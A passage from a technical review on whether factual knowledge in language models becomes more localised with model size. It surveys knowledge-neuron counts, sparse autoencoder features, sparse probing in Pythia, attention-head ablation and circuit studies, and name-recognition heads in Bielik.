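| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

When Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same cell. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, also had candidate cells in its early layers, but their effects were weaker.

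All seven models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so size cannot explain these differences. If OpenLLaMA-7B had been a small model and Qwen2.5-7B a large one, the results would have looked like strong evidence that facts become more localised with size.

Entity cells are consistent with the finding that knowledge neurons depend on wording. A model could identify Obama through one early neuron and still express his birthplace through different late neurons depending on how the question is worded.

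### Features instead of neurons

Under superposition, each neuron takes part in several features, so neurons may be the wrong unit to count. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared such features with knowledge neurons in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

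Removing a fact's features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85 per cent, 1.9 times as much as removing its knowledge neurons. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60 per cent, three times as much as removing a single neuron. The features were also easier to interpret. When another language model predicted how active each unit would be, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual activity for features, four times the figure for neurons.

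Features also worked better for erasing facts. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then removed them by changing MLP weights. Feature-based erasure scored about 0.7 for generalising to new wordings, compared with 0.25 for neuron-based erasure, and damaged unrelated facts much less.

Part of this advantage comes from how features and neurons were compared. The most effective features described the residual stream after an MLP block, so removing one can remove the combined output of many neurons in many layers. Features of the MLP activations are more comparable to neurons, and their effect was only about a tenth smaller. But removing any feature also replaces the layer's activity with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which may cause some of the effect.

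A fact that depends on one feature can still be spread across many neurons. Researchers also choose the number of features. For Gemma-2 2B, Chen and colleagues compared sets of 9,216 to 73,728 features per layer and found that the larger sets divided existing features into finer ones. The number and share of features linked to a fact could therefore change while the model stayed the same. They also tested whether features outperform neurons in two sizes of Gemma-2, but did not test whether facts are more concentrated in one size than in the other.

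### Counts at different model sizes

Niu and colleagues provide the closest thing to a count of knowledge neurons across model sizes. They searched three models for the neurons of ParaRel facts and reported how many passed with both thresholds at their starting values, without the adjustment used in the original study. The averages below are over their 34 relations.

| Model | MLP neurons | Knowledge neurons per fact | Share of MLP neurons |
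|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36,864 | 6.0 | 0.016% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | 12.5 | 0.034% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 352,256 | 3.0 | 0.0009% |

From GPT-2 small to LLaMA-2-7B, the count falls by a factor of four and the share by a factor of almost 40. At face value, the larger model is more localised by both measures. However, the counts for BERT-base and GPT-2 small differ by a factor of two, even though the two models have the same number of MLP neurons. Differences in design and training can therefore change the count considerably, and LLaMA-2 differs from GPT-2 in both.

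The paraphrase filter may also explain the low count. In 12 of the 34 relations, LLaMA-2 averaged fewer than one knowledge neuron per fact, so for some facts no neuron passed the filter. The model must still use some neurons to produce those answers. It probably used different neurons for different wordings, and the filter rejected them, which would fit the high proportion of inconsistent facts in the LLaMA models. Niu and colleagues also measured how similar the attribution scores were across prompts, using a scale from 0 to 1 and no threshold. The averages were 0.52 for BERT, 0.55 for GPT-2 and 0.46 for LLaMA-2, which differ much less than the counts do.

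In the available results, removing the credited neurons does less damage in larger models. It should do more if a fact depended on fewer neurons in those models. In the erasure test across wordings, Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons credited for a single wording and tested the model on that same wording. For consistent facts, the erasure scored 0.55 in GPT-2, 0.33 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.28 in LLaMA-3-8B. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing grammar neurons had less effect in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, and suggested that each neuron matters less in a larger model.

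Editing results are also poor in larger models. Dai and colleagues installed a new answer in BERT for 34.4 per cent of facts by changing about four neurons. Niu and colleagues cite later tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded for 47.9 per cent of CounterFact cases in T5-XL, an encoder-decoder model with about 3 billion parameters, but for only 1.7 per cent in GPT-J. T5-XL and GPT-J differ in design as well as size, and the BERT test used other facts, so these results do not isolate the effect of size either.

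LLaMA-2's low count is therefore weak evidence of localisation, because the neurons that pass the filter seem to account for less of the answer than they do in smaller models. A better test would use several sizes of one model family. For each wording of a fact, it would switch off neurons in order of their scores until the right answer's logit had fallen by a fixed amount. It would then compare how many neurons this took at each size, and how many of them recurred across wordings.

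## Sparse probing: how specialised neurons are at different sizes

Attribution works back from an answer to the neurons that influence it, whereas sparse probing looks for neurons whose activity reveals a property of the input text, such as its language or the occupation of a person it mentions. It then measures how many neurons are needed to detect that property. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse probing to seven sizes of Pythia. All seven models learned from the same texts in the same order, so the comparison avoids the differences in training data that weaken most of the evidence on knowledge neurons.

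### How a k-sparse probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activity without changing the model. To find neurons for French, for example, the researcher runs texts in several languages through the model, records the activation of every MLP neuron in a layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the French texts from the rest. An ordinary probe can use all the neurons in the layer, while a k-sparse probe can use at most k, so with k = 1 it uses a single neuron.

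A layer of Pythia-6.9B has 16,384 neurons, too many to try every combination, so Gurnee and colleagues first scored each neuron by how much its average activation differs between examples with and without the property. They kept the top 1,024 neurons in each layer and trained a probe on them. They then dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe, repeating this as k, the number of neurons in the probe, fell from 256 to 1.

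They tested each probe on examples it had not seen in training. Precision is the fraction of the probe's positive classifications that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 900 test texts are French, and that a probe labels 110 texts as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.82, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 score is 0.86.

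A property has a sparse representation if a probe scores high with one neuron (k = 1) and adding more neurons improves the score little. Many properties are sparse by this standard. Averaged over all models and properties, probes on the best layer scored 0.83 with one well-chosen neuron and 0.89 with eight. Probes on randomly chosen neurons scored 0.57 with one and 0.76 with eight. Many neurons therefore carry some information about a typical property, so a successful one-neuron probe does not show that other neurons lack that information.

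### Results for seven sizes of Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues probed models ranging from 70 million parameters (12,288 MLP neurons) to 6.9 billion (524,288 MLP neurons) for more than 100 properties in ten groups. For each model, they averaged the best layer's score over the properties in each group.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score. The trend was clearest for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. For some of these properties, only the larger models had a single neuron that predicted them well. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words such as "social security" barely changed with size. The smallest models needed the fewest neurons for some of the simplest properties of the text itself.

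Gurnee and colleagues attribute the mixture to two mechanisms that theory predicts. Larger models learn rarer features, as in the quantisation model, and split broad features into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons to detect all of these uses.

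The compound words show that a neuron can score highly on a probe without being specialised. Many individual neurons in early layers distinguished "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases containing "social" or "security". On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" from everything else. This is superposition in a real language model, and a one-neuron probe with a narrow set of counterexamples would not have revealed it.

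The comparison could exaggerate the trend for two reasons. A larger model has more neurons and usually more layers to choose from, and the best of many candidates tends to score higher than the best of a few. The score at k = 1 can also rise because the larger model has learned more facts. If a small model has never learned who somebody is, a probe can't recover that person's occupation from any number of its neurons. A higher score for one neuron would show that knowledge has become more concentrated only if it rose relative to the score for 256 neurons.

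The same number of neurons, k, is a smaller share of a layer in a larger model. The largest probes use 256 neurons, which is an eighth of a layer in Pythia-70M but only a sixty-fourth in Pythia-6.9B. So even the properties that needed the same number of neurons at every size became more localised as a share of the layer.

### What a neuron for athletes says about facts

The factual properties were a person's sex or gender, whether they were alive, their political party, six occupations and five kinds of athlete. Gurnee and colleagues took these details from Wikidata and searched a large collection of text for passages that mention these people. They cut each passage off after the name and used only the activations at the surname. They included each name at most three times in a dataset because they wanted to find neurons for general knowledge rather than for individuals.

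A neuron that passes this test marks a category. It may be active for thousands of footballers, but it cannot contain the separate fact that each one plays football. Something earlier in the model must connect each name with the category, and the probe doesn't show how many components that takes. A model could have one neuron for footballers and still spread the link between one player's name and football over thousands of weights.

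The model may not need to recall the person's occupation. Each example included up to 128 tokens of text ending with the name, and if that text comes from a match report, the person is probably an athlete. In Pythia-6.9B, the neurons for particular kinds of athlete responded to words about the sport in general, except the neuron for ice hockey players, which appeared to respond to Canada.

A probe also needs more neurons to identify a narrower category, even when the model stores that category no differently. A model with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football could identify a living female footballer by combining all three. A one-neuron probe would then do badly and a three-neuron probe would do well, even though each neuron is specialised.

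Gurnee and colleagues tried to show that the factual neurons affect the model's answers. They switched off individual neurons while the model classified people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive, and found very little effect. Either the model had already computed the fact and the neurons responded to it, or other neurons could make up for the loss. In both cases, recall doesn't depend on the neuron that best reveals the fact.

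Gurnee and colleagues also trained probes to classify CounterFact statements as true or false. Sparse probes did poorly, and scores kept improving until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, when the probe on the best layer classified 90 per cent of statements correctly. They suspect that even this probe detected the model's reaction to an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

The probing results therefore support the claim that, as Pythia models grow, single neurons become better indicators of the categories people belong to. These probes cannot determine whether the association between one person and one category also becomes more localised.

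### One French neuron in a small and a large model

Switching off a neuron measures its importance more directly than probing it does. Gurnee and colleagues used probes to find neurons that respond to French text, set one of them to zero at every token, and measured the change in the model's loss. Almost all of the increase in loss was on French text.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-6.9B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
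| MLP neurons | 12,288 | 524,288 | 43 times as many |
| One neuron as a share of them | 0.0081% | 0.00019% | 43 times smaller |
| Rise in loss on French text | 8% | 0.2% | 40 times smaller |

The French neuron has a far smaller absolute effect in the larger model, but it is also a far smaller part of that model, so its effect relative to its share of the model is about the same at both sizes. This may be because French occupies a similar share of the neurons in both models, which would mean the larger one has about 43 times as many French neurons. French would then be spread over more neurons in the larger model while still being confined to the same fraction of them.

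The close match between 40 and 43 is partly luck. The published figures are rounded, so the true fall in the effect could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 57-fold. The percentages also refer to different baselines, because the larger model already predicts text better. If its loss on French were half the small model's, the absolute increase in loss would be 80 times smaller.

The experiment also compares two different neurons, each among the best indicators of French in its own model, and their roles may differ. The small model may rely on its neuron for French in general, while the large model may have many other neurons that also respond to French. A fair comparison would require removing all the French neurons from each model.

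Later studies of groups of neurons suggest that such partners exist. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies language-specific neurons in Mistral-Nemo-12B. Among six of the languages, the number ranges from 2,028 for Georgian to 8,239 for Welsh, although these counts depend on the selection rule. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that intervening on a whole set of language-selective neurons raises the loss on that language by 1.82 to 3.37 nats, which divides the probability of the correct next token by 6 to 29 on average. A single neuron can therefore be enough to detect a language even though the model uses many neurons to process it.

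### Evidence that neurons become less distinct

Other researchers have concluded that larger models have fewer specialised neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French ablation in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and again found that the effect shrank with size. They proposed that larger models perform better partly because they rely less on single-feature neurons. The ablation only weakly supports this idea, because a neuron can respond only to French in both a small and a large model and still matter less in the large one if more neurons there help process French.

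Their follow-up measured the neurons' responses. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, gave each activation $z$ a score for how far it lies from the neuron's mean $\bar{z}$, relative to the neuron's variance $S^2$:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

The score averages about 1 over all inputs. A neuron that is fully active on one of nine equally common languages and silent on the others scores 8 for that language and 0.125 for the rest. A neuron whose activity doesn't depend on language scores about 1 for all nine.

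The researchers drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The test material covered nine natural languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, but no factual properties. For each neuron, they found the category with the highest average score. They then measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores in that category and scores for all inputs, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This gap narrowed as the models grew, and the average scores fell too. The main exception was the 70-million-parameter model on programming languages, where probes also had difficulty finding good neurons.

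The two studies sampled different neurons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues. Researchers use probing to find the best neuron for a property, while a random sample shows what typical neurons are like. Suppose, as an invented example, that Pythia-70M has 50 specialised neurons and Pythia-6.9B has 500. The larger model's best neurons may also be more precise. But it has so many more neurons overall that a random sample of 1,000 from each model would contain about four specialised neurons from the small model and only one from the large model.

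The two studies partly agree about the best neurons. In Wang and colleagues' own probes, the ten best neurons for programming languages had much lower F1 scores in the smallest model than in the larger ones, which is consistent with the earlier result.

The choice of features may account for more of the disagreement. A neuron that responds to all French text and nothing else has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.89 on the nine languages. If a larger model replaces it with neurons that each respond to a quarter of French texts, the statistic for each falls to 0.22, although each is more specialised. Their average score would not fall, however, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Both measures would fall if more neurons specialised in subjects that the nine languages do not distinguish, such as sport or law.

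The studies' findings also differ on which layers are most specialised, even within the same models. Gurnee and colleagues found the clearest signs of superposition in the first quarter of the layers, and most of the neurons for languages and other broad contexts in the middle layers, but Wang and colleagues consider the middle layers the least specialised. Model size cannot explain this difference, which suggests the two methods measure different things.

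A third measure shows no clear trend. Gurnee and colleagues had suggested that strong input weights combined with a large negative bias are a sign of superposition. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) used these quantities to compare models. By this measure, Pythia-410M was more specialised than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less specialised than Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 Large and XL were more specialised than GPT-2 Medium. The measure comes from an idealised model of superposition, and other things can affect weights and biases, so these results are not strong evidence against a trend.

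### Shared neurons up to 30 billion parameters

A larger study suggests that specialised neurons can become sharper and more numerous while the typical neuron becomes less distinct. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that behave alike in separately trained models. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of similarly sized models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart by activation correlation. The models had between 100 million and 30 billion parameters, and about 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

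The number of matched neurons, $R$, followed a power law in the total number of neurons, $N$:

$$R \propto N^{\alpha}, \qquad 0.5 \lesssim \alpha \lesssim 0.7$$

A model with ten times as many neurons has three to five times as many matched neurons, so their share of all neurons is between a third and a half of the smaller model's. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to search does not by itself explain the result.

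The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. In three model families, each one's output became more concentrated on a small set of vocabulary tokens, while the unmatched neurons stayed unselective. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the text that most activated the matched neurons shifted towards code and mathematics.

One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, whose strongest activations also came from JavaScript, scored 0.09.

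They explain the pattern as a competition for limited space. Let features have a rank $r$, with the most useful first, and a usefulness proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be the strength of a feature's signal in its best neuron relative to interference from other features. If the total of all $s_r$ can grow only in proportion to $N$, and making a signal clearer brings diminishing returns, the best allocation is

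$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0, \qquad r_0 \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

Features beyond rank $r_0$ have no clear neuron and remain in superposition. With $\beta = 2$, a model with four times as many neurons has room for twice as many clear features, and the signals of features that were already clear become about four times as strong. The theory assumes that the number of features always exceeds the number of neurons, so it would not apply if superposition disappeared in large models.

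*Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes a similar division among the neurons that influence predictions of rare tokens. A small group had exceptional influence, and influence fell steadily and then steeply across the rest. The pattern was the same in three sizes of GPT-2 and three of Pythia, ranging from about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It may be relevant to factual knowledge, since many answers are rare names, but a neuron's influence on rare tokens in general is not evidence that it holds a particular fact.

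The number of specialised neurons is also unlikely to grow as fast as the number of facts a model stores. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that GPT-3, which has about 5 million neurons, stores information about more people than it has neurons. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-6.9B, the number of parameters grows about a hundredfold, but the number of matched neurons would grow only 7- to 14-fold at the exponents Dravid and colleagues measured. Their method misses specialised neurons that have no counterpart in another model family, so the true number could grow faster. But if the number of stored facts grows roughly in proportion to parameters, as capacity does in small trained models, the fraction of facts that can have a specialised neuron shrinks as models grow.

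## Ablating heads and finding circuits in small and large models

Sparse probes find neurons that carry information, but a model may not use that information to answer. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers switch components off. They often start with attention heads, because even a large model has only a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands of neurons. They either count how many heads they can remove before the model fails at a task, or look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that can do the task without the rest of the model.

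### Removing heads one after another

The simplest experiment sets one head's output to zero, runs the model on a set of prompts and measures how much worse the answers get. Repeating this for every head gives a ranking. The researcher then removes heads one by one, starting from the top of the ranking, until performance has fallen by a chosen amount, often 80 per cent.

A strictly greedy search would retest all the remaining heads after each removal, because a head that did nothing while another was working may become essential once that other head is gone. Ranking 1,024 heads once takes 1,024 tests, while re-ranking the remaining heads for each of the first 100 removals takes about 97,000. With a single ranking, two heads that can replace each other both end up near the bottom, since removing either one alone changes little. The final count then includes all the unimportant heads removed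 before them. A high count can therefore mean that many heads contribute, or that a few important heads have backups.

Mistakes in the code can also change which heads look important. The heads in a layer produce separate outputs, which a matrix mixes before the layer adds the result to the residual stream. To remove one head, the researcher has to zero its output before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that instead zeroed a slice of the mixed result, which removes a little of every head's output. On a simple copying task in GPT-2 small, the head scores from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.06, and their top five heads did not overlap.

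Accuracy is also a coarse measure of damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right, so removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing any of its answers. Huang therefore ranked heads by the change in the log-probability of the right answer.

### How automatic circuit discovery works

The standard example of a circuit comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In a corrupted version of the prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer becomes "John". To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the model on the original prompt but replace the output of every component outside the circuit with its output on the corrupted prompt. If the model still answers "Mary", they call the circuit faithful.

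Testing every connection between components in this way would take too long in a large model, so most recent studies estimate the effects. A common method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which resembles the method for finding knowledge neurons. In its version for single components, the score of component $c$ is

$$s_c = (a'_c - a_c)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_c}(x_j)$$

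Here $a_c$ and $a'_c$ are the component's outputs on the original and corrupted prompts, $M$ measures performance on the task, and the $x_j$ are $m$ points on a straight line between the two inputs. The number of runs doesn't depend on model size. The researcher then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring components and checks it with real interventions.

Circuit sizes are not comparable with counts from cumulative ablation, because circuit discovery finds how many components are enough for a task, while ablation finds how many must be removed before the model fails. If a model has ten independent routes to an answer, each using two heads, then two heads are enough to produce the answer, but a researcher must remove at least ten to prevent it.

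### The same algorithm with more parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) applied EAP-IG to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides the task with John and Mary, the models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, complete a war's end date with a year later than its start, and choose "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet". None of these tasks tests factual recall. For each task, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance. All but the weakest model ended training with about the same performance on each task, so differences in ability are less of a problem here than in studies of facts.

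They examined the task with John and Mary in detail and found largely the same algorithm in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to direct attention away from "John", and a last group either copies "Mary" to the end of the prompt or lowers the logit of the repeated name. At the final step, heads of the expected types accounted for more than 70 per cent of the effect on the answer. The smallest of these models lacked one type of head found in the others.

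The heads that carry out the algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 started copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped after about 30 billion, with no lasting loss of performance. A mechanism's position therefore depends partly on when training stops, so a difference in position between two models may not be due to their size.

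Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for the name and verb tasks, and 0.9 for the year task. Tigges and colleagues conclude that in larger models more heads take on the same roles, and that the extra heads do not necessarily become more specialised. If factual recall works the same way, it should be spread across a greater number of components in larger models.

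The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Pythia has six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Only the correlation for years does. Tigges and colleagues also averaged circuit sizes over the whole of training, including early stages when, by their own account, the circuits mean little. And a correlation doesn't measure how fast circuits grow. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLP blocks and Pythia-2.8B has 1,056, so a circuit would need about 20 times as many components in the larger model to keep the same share. If it grew by less than that, the task would become more localised by share even though it used more components.

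For another ability, induction, the circuit shows no clear growth with parameter count. An induction head continues a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts "B". Xu found an induction circuit of 11 heads in Pythia-410M but 3 in Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B has a third as many heads in total, 128 instead of 384, so the circuits take up similar shares of the heads, 2.9 per cent in Pythia-410M and 2.3 per cent in Pythia-1B. Circuits in two other models with about a billion active parameters had 3 and 4 heads.

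For facts, the closest parallel is the work of Lv and colleagues, who describe the same steps of recall in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2 7B. The algorithm for recalling a fact may therefore also persist across sizes, but the number of heads that carry it out could still differ.

### Forty-five components in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early test on a very large model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), they studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. They calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average for A, B, C and D. Eighty per cent of the total positive contribution came from 45 components: 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads (0.6 per cent) and 13 of its 80 MLP blocks (16 per cent). When they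 replaced these components' outputs with those from a question with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

This shows that a very large model can confine one step of a task to fewer than 1 per cent of its components. It doesn't show a trend with model size, because Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter no more often than chance and so had no comparable circuit. The 45 components also cover only the end of the process. One head in layer 24, for example, acted mainly by passing information about the correct answer to later heads. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the model finds the letter once it has identified the right answer, and left the recall of the underlying knowledge to future work.

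### Factual recall in three sizes of Pythia

Venkatesh's head counts give the most direct comparison of recall across model sizes. He used 493 prompts with single-token answers, such as "The capital of France is". The table shows his counts for 80 per cent damage in Pythia alongside the number of heads in each model. It covers both the 84 facts that all three models know and all the facts that each model knows.

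| Model | Total heads | Heads removed, shared facts | Share of heads | Heads removed, own facts | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 94% | 135 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 50 | 13% | 36 | 9.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 93 | 9.1% | 4 | 0.4% |

From the second-largest model to the largest, recall of the shared facts becomes more distributed by count but more localised by share. Recall of each model's own facts becomes much more localised by both measures.

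The low count of four probably reflects fragile answers more than concentrated recall. Venkatesh reports that Pythia-6.9B has an average logit gap of 0.65 on its own facts and 1.10 on the shared ones. If the gap is measured between the right answer and its closest alternative, the right answer is about twice as probable as the alternative on the model's own facts and three times as probable on the shared facts. Removing all the heads in layer 16 reduced the model's accuracy on its own facts to zero, whereas removing the heads in any single layer reduced accuracy on the shared facts by at most 30 per cent. The shared facts are therefore the better basis for comparing model sizes.

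The figure for Pythia-160M is also hard to interpret. With 135 of 144 heads gone, the model has almost no attention left, so the result may only mean that the ranking missed the heads that matter. Venkatesh describes scoring each head once, without rescoring after each removal, which inflates the count if other heads can take over from those removed. Without Pythia-160M, the smallest model, the only evidence for a trend in the share of heads is a fall from 13 to 9 per cent between two models.

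The other two tasks in the study depended on fewer heads than recall did. In the task with John and Mary, 80 per cent damage required ablating 5 heads in Pythia-160M, 2 in Pythia-1.4B and 3 in Pythia-6.9B. Disrupting the continuation of repeated patterns required ablating 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, while Pythia-160M could not do the task. For both tasks, as for recall, the share of heads required falls from Pythia-1.4B to Pythia-6.9B. The total number of heads rises 2.7-fold between those models, so the share falls whenever the count grows more slowly than that.

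### When one ablation disables seven heads

The results for Qwen2.5 look very different. According to the main table, a single ablation did 80 per cent damage to recall in all three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on both sets of facts. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which heads share key and value matrices. Many current models use it or something similar, so if he is right, large models may be easier to analyse than researchers expect.

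Part of the contrast arises because one ablation can disable several heads. In Qwen2.5, removing one shared set disables six heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven in the other two. The next table gives the number of heads disabled when performance had fallen by 80 per cent.

| Task | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
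| Repeated patterns | 22 | 12–36 | 28 | 14–42 |
| Recall, shared facts | 50 | 6 | 93 | 7 |
| Recall, own facts | 36 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The results for repeated patterns are given as ranges because it took six ablations in each Qwen model, and these may have hit between two and six different sets. Measured by number of heads, Pythia is more concentrated than Qwen on the John and Mary task, but the two families may not differ on repeated patterns. Pythia-6.9B also needs fewer heads than Qwen2.5-7B for the facts it gets right.

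A large difference remains for shared facts, but the two families' sets of shared facts are not alike. The smallest Pythia model recalls few facts, so the Pythia models have only 84 easy ones in common. The smallest Qwen model recalls 267, and the three Qwen models have 230 in common. Easier facts seem to survive more ablation, at least in Pythia, so part of the difference between 93 heads and 7 may come from how easy the facts are.

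### A bottleneck that unrelated tasks share

In the two larger Qwen models, the critical set of heads is in the first layer, and Venkatesh's lists of the most important heads show that recall and the John and Mary task both depend on it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 6 matters most for recall and heads 6 to 10 matter most for choosing the name. All of these heads use the second of the layer's two key-value sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top heads for both tasks use the first of four key-value sets.

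Both names are in the prompt, so choosing between John and Mary requires no stored fact. These heads therefore look more like a general bottleneck than a store of facts. Removing one set disables half of the first layer's heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a quarter in the larger one, which may garble the model's representation of any text.

Venkatesh's control experiments do not exclude this. Removing heads from other layers did no damage and sometimes improved performance, so zeroing a head does not always cause the collapse. A better control would be to remove the first-layer set and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text, but the paper does not report this. It is also unclear how much damage removing a single set does, because the paper gives the same remaining accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.7 per cent, for removing one set as for removing the whole layer.

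Early heads can also matter most in models without grouped-query attention. In GPT-2 small, where each head has its own matrices, Huang found that four of the five most important heads for copying were in the first two layers. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads. But it also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to sums by 0.27. The difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant, and it shrank when Huang repeated the experiment with more prompts. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the effect was more clearly specific to copying.

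In circuit studies, ablation may often damage a model generally, not just on the task being studied. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built circuits for six tasks, from addition to school science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then switched off each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. When they used the attribution method EAP-IG to find the circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which the models seem to need for almost everything.

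When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons, the damage was much more specific to the task. However, they defined a task's circuit as the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples, and only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a typical example's circuit met that standard. This resembles the finding that knowledge neurons change with the wording of a question. Neither kind of circuit can show whether larger models use more or fewer components, because Li and Subramani fixed each example's circuit at a chosen percentage of the model.

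### Whether grouped-query attention is the cause

Venkatesh's results for the smallest Qwen model weaken his explanation. His main table lists one ablation for recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the text gives eight and places the most important head in layer 4. Other figures in the paper fit eight better. Removing all 14 heads in the first layer lowered accuracy by 36 per cent, and removing those in layer 4 as well left it at 12.7 per cent. The model had answered 54 per cent of the 493 prompts correctly, so if the 12.7 per cent refers to the same prompts, accuracy fell by about 77 per cent. One ablation is unlikely to have done more than 80 per cent damage if removing 28 heads did less.

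If eight is correct, the number of ablations fell from eight to one as the model grew from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. All the Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, so the drop must have another cause, which could be size. Venkatesh calls it a phase transition, meaning a sudden reorganisation above a critical size. Three models are too few to establish that, because a gradual change could look the same with no model tested between the two smallest.

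*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that LLaMA models, which use grouped-query attention, depend mostly on early MLP blocks for recall. This also counts against grouped-query attention as a sufficient cause. However, the study blocked groups of layers rather than single heads, so Venkatesh's count could still be low in LLaMA.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in tokenisation and training methods as well as training data. Venkatesh also prompted them differently, giving Pythia unfinished sentences and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Without such models, the reason for the difference between the two families remains unclear.

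### Heads that respond to familiar names

Before a model can recall a fact about somebody, it has to recognise the name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied this step in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, using prompts about famous and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each attention head, Brzezinka measured how widely it spread its attention over the prompt, and how well this measure alone separated famous names from invented ones. Heads that separate them well in all four domains would be candidates for a general recognition mechanism.

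| Model | Attention heads | Average correlation of head scores between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 384 | 0.27 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 960 | 0.50 |
| Bielik 7B | 1,280 | 0.52 |
| Bielik 11B | 1,600 | 0.56 |

Many heads carried the signal, and at every size only one or two were among the best 20 in all four domains. But the domains relied on more similar heads as the models grew. Larger models may use more general heads to recognise names, whether the name belongs to a city or a musician. The trend is not very firm, because most of the increase in similarity came between the two smallest models, and the 7-billion-parameter model is a cut-down version of a larger one. The prompts about cities also asked a different question from those about people, which may have lowered the correlations.

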